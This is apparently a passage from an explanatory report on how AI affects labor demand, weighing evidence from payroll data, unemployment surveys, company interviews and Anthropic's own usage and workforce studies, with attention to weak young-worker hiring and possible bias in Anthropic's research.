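A firm can also employ more people overall but fewer of one kind. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) built a model that separates two effects of adopting AI: a change in the firm's overall productivity, which affects its demand for all workers, and a change in the tasks left for each type of worker.

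Even if all the premises hold at one firm, employment across the economy may not fall, because the four bookkeepers could find other jobs, though they would still bear the burden of looking for them.

### Which workers might gain

Appel and colleagues argued that automation could raise demand for experienced staff. API customers pay by the token, so they have a reason to send Claude only as much context as a task needs. Across tasks, inputs that were 1% longer came with outputs that were 0.38% longer. At that rate, an output twice as long goes with an input about six times as long. Appel and colleagues treated longer output as a rough sign of complexity and concluded that complex tasks need disproportionately more context.

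For some tasks, that context is easy to supply. A firm that wants Claude to restructure part of a program can give it access to the code. But a sales strategy for an important client may depend on things that only the account executives know and that nobody has written down. Appel and colleagues therefore suggested that workers with such tacit knowledge could see higher demand and wages, even as entry-level workers face worse prospects.

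The elasticity is weaker support for this than it seems. Input length explains only 29% of the variation in output length, so the result depends on which variable is used to predict the other. Predicting input from output with the same data gives an elasticity of about 0.77 (0.294 divided by 0.382). By that calculation, tasks with twice the output have only about 1.7 times the input, so complex tasks don't need disproportionately more context. The data also don't show whether the context came from an experienced employee or a database.

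There is other evidence that knowledge helps, but weaker evidence that long experience does. Anthropic found that people who knew more about the subject of a Claude Code session succeeded more often, though experts did only modestly better than intermediate users.

The two explanations Appel and colleagues gave for rising delegation on Claude.ai also imply different consequences for workers. If delegation is rising because better models let Claude do more tasks alone, the people who do those tasks are at greater risk. If it is rising because users are learning to delegate, the workers who adapt best may earn more while others lose out.

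The March 2026 edition of the index gave some evidence that experience with AI helps users, though not by leading them to delegate more. Longer-standing Claude.ai users delegated less than newcomers and succeeded more often. Anthropic put the difference in success at about 5 percentage points overall, 3 points when comparing users on the same narrow tasks, and 4 points after also controlling for model, country and type of use.

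Claude itself judged which conversations succeeded. Early adopters may also differ from later ones in ways that these controls miss, and the data exclude people who got poor results and stopped using Claude. Even if practice does cause success, it helps the person in the conversation, and there may be no employee in the conversation when a company's software sends requests to Claude automatically.

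### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most prominent evidence of an effect on employment comes from the revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records covering millions of workers through June 2026 from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. The paper finds no widespread displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

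The 19% is the shortfall in employment of young people in more exposed jobs relative to those in less exposed jobs, not a layoff rate. If both groups had started at 100 and the less exposed group had grown to 110, the more exposed group would now be at about 89. Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, and relatively little from workers leaving or losing jobs.

This study also comes closest to testing whether automation, as the index defines it, goes with job losses. In the earlier version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment had changed mainly in occupations where AI automates work instead of augmenting it. In the August 2026 revision, they report that employment fell mainly where AI use substitutes for human tasks and was flat or rising where it complements workers.

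The original study took this split from the Economic Index's Claude.ai conversations. It came out in August 2025, before Anthropic had published any API data, so it could not have used the 77% sample. The summary of the revision does not name the usage data behind the split. The original result therefore links weaker employment to automated chat use in an occupation. This is some reason to worry about automated API use, but it doesn't measure the effect of that use.

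There are good reasons not to treat the 19% as the effect of AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not causal estimates. The gap shrinks when they control for education. It is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and some of the trends began before generative AI. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the revision, adds that the results became more sensitive to the choice of model once the researchers controlled for changes in each firm's overall hiring.

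The timing is also a problem for some related studies. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, cites other research that found similar declines in the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the US and UK, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out in November of that year, and in fall 2023, 3.7% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. It is hard to see how AI could have caused much of a decline that started so early.

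### Observed exposure and unemployment

In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and McCrory, both economists at Anthropic, published a study that used the index's automation data directly. They built a measure called observed exposure, which estimates how much of an occupation's work Claude already does. A task counts if a language model could in theory speed it up and the task appears often enough in work-related Claude use. Fully automated use gets full weight, and augmentative use gets half. They then average the task scores for each occupation, weighting each task by the time workers spend on it.

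Suppose one task takes half of a worker's time and is fully automated, another takes 30% and is done collaboratively with Claude, and the rest of the job hardly appears in Claude traffic. Collaborative use counts half as much as automation, so the job's exposure score is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.3), or 65%. Computer programmers have the highest score of any occupation, at 75%, and 30% of workers have a score of zero.

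Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government survey, to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among those with zero exposure. The gap had barely changed since the release of ChatGPT, and the change was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They estimated that the method could detect a relative increase of about 1 percentage point, enough to detect a recession among white-collar workers, but it could miss a smaller effect. McCrory's July 2026 update, with newer data, again found no relative deterioration.

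AI may have reduced hiring of young workers. The rate at which 22- to 25-year-olds started jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI was 14% lower than in 2022, though this result was only just statistically significant. There was no such fall among workers over 25.

The half weight for augmentation is Massenkoff and McCrory's assumption, not a result, so the study can't show that automated use is worse for workers than collaborative use. A better test would include the two kinds of use separately in the analysis and compare their effects.

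Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the same government survey to study the summer of 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young workers without degrees. The result was the same when they also counted people who wanted a job but did not meet the usual definition of unemployment.

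These findings are compatible with the ADP results. A graduate who can't find a programming job may take a different job or go back to school, which lowers employment of young programmers without adding to the unemployment figures. A graduate whose other job pays less is worse off, but much less so than one who is unemployed for a long time.

### What companies report

Interviews can show what firms did because of AI, which employment statistics can't easily do. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, reports that two-thirds of the companies in *Working with AI* said they were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job because the company eliminated their position. Most of the cuts in hiring were at companies that planned to expand with their existing staff. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. At one company,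 an agent now checks whether documents meet the rules for approval, and planned hiring of human reviewers has fallen by over 90%.

That last case fits the displacement argument well because the company delegated a task that people would otherwise have done, and it hired fewer people. Many companies also cut back on contractors, especially offshore ones, whose job losses would not appear in US employment data.

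The interviews can't show how common any of this is. The researchers chose companies for variety, not to represent the economy, and all of them were Claude customers. They interviewed no firms that had tried AI and given up. Managers may also prefer not to discuss layoffs with a supplier, or credit AI for a hiring freeze that had other causes.

Anthropic also studied its own workforce in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), which combined employment records, data on AI use and staff interviews. According to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), the study found that the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% to 9% after early 2025, and the junior share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. Wallstreetcn reported that in an April 2026 survey, about a third of the managers of machine-learning teams and a fifth of software engineering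 managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

Junior employees' share can fall while their number grows. Anthropic tripled in size, and if its technical staff did too, the number of junior technical employees roughly doubled. Anthropic is also a very unusual employer, because it builds the product and its staff know how to use it. The share may also have fallen because the company became able to attract more experienced applicants. The managers' answers are better evidence that AI played a part than the hiring shares are.

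### Why heavy delegators are optimistic

Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and linked each person's answers to a sample of up to 20 of their sessions. In the results, published in June 2026, people with a higher share of automated sessions were more optimistic about how AI would affect their pay, job security and ability to find a new job, as well as the meaning, autonomy and human contact in their work. If delegation threatened the people who do it, they might be expected to worry more.

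People who already like AI may delegate more. Anthropic could not rule this out, although controlling for how long respondents had used Claude made little difference. The sample is also far from typical of workers. About 30% of respondents had computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees, and the sample excluded people who had used Claude for fewer than five sessions in the period.

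A more basic problem is that the survey asked the people who delegate tasks to Claude, who may not be the people whose work it takes over. An engineer who builds an automated billing system can reasonably expect a raise, while the clerk who used to send the bills may never have used Claude. Respondents seem to have recognized this risk to others. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, but over a third saw a greater than 60% chance that a junior colleague would lose theirs.

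Anthropic produced much of this evidence and sells the product it studies. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) noted that the company has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary, to attract users and investors. Researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the motives behind Anthropic's study of its own workforce, which came out shortly before an expected stock market listing. Anthropic also has reasons to play down layoffs, which could put off customers and bring regulation, so its commercial interests could bias its findings in either direction. The Stanford payroll study is more independent, though its original split between automating and augmenting uses depended on Anthropic's data and labels.
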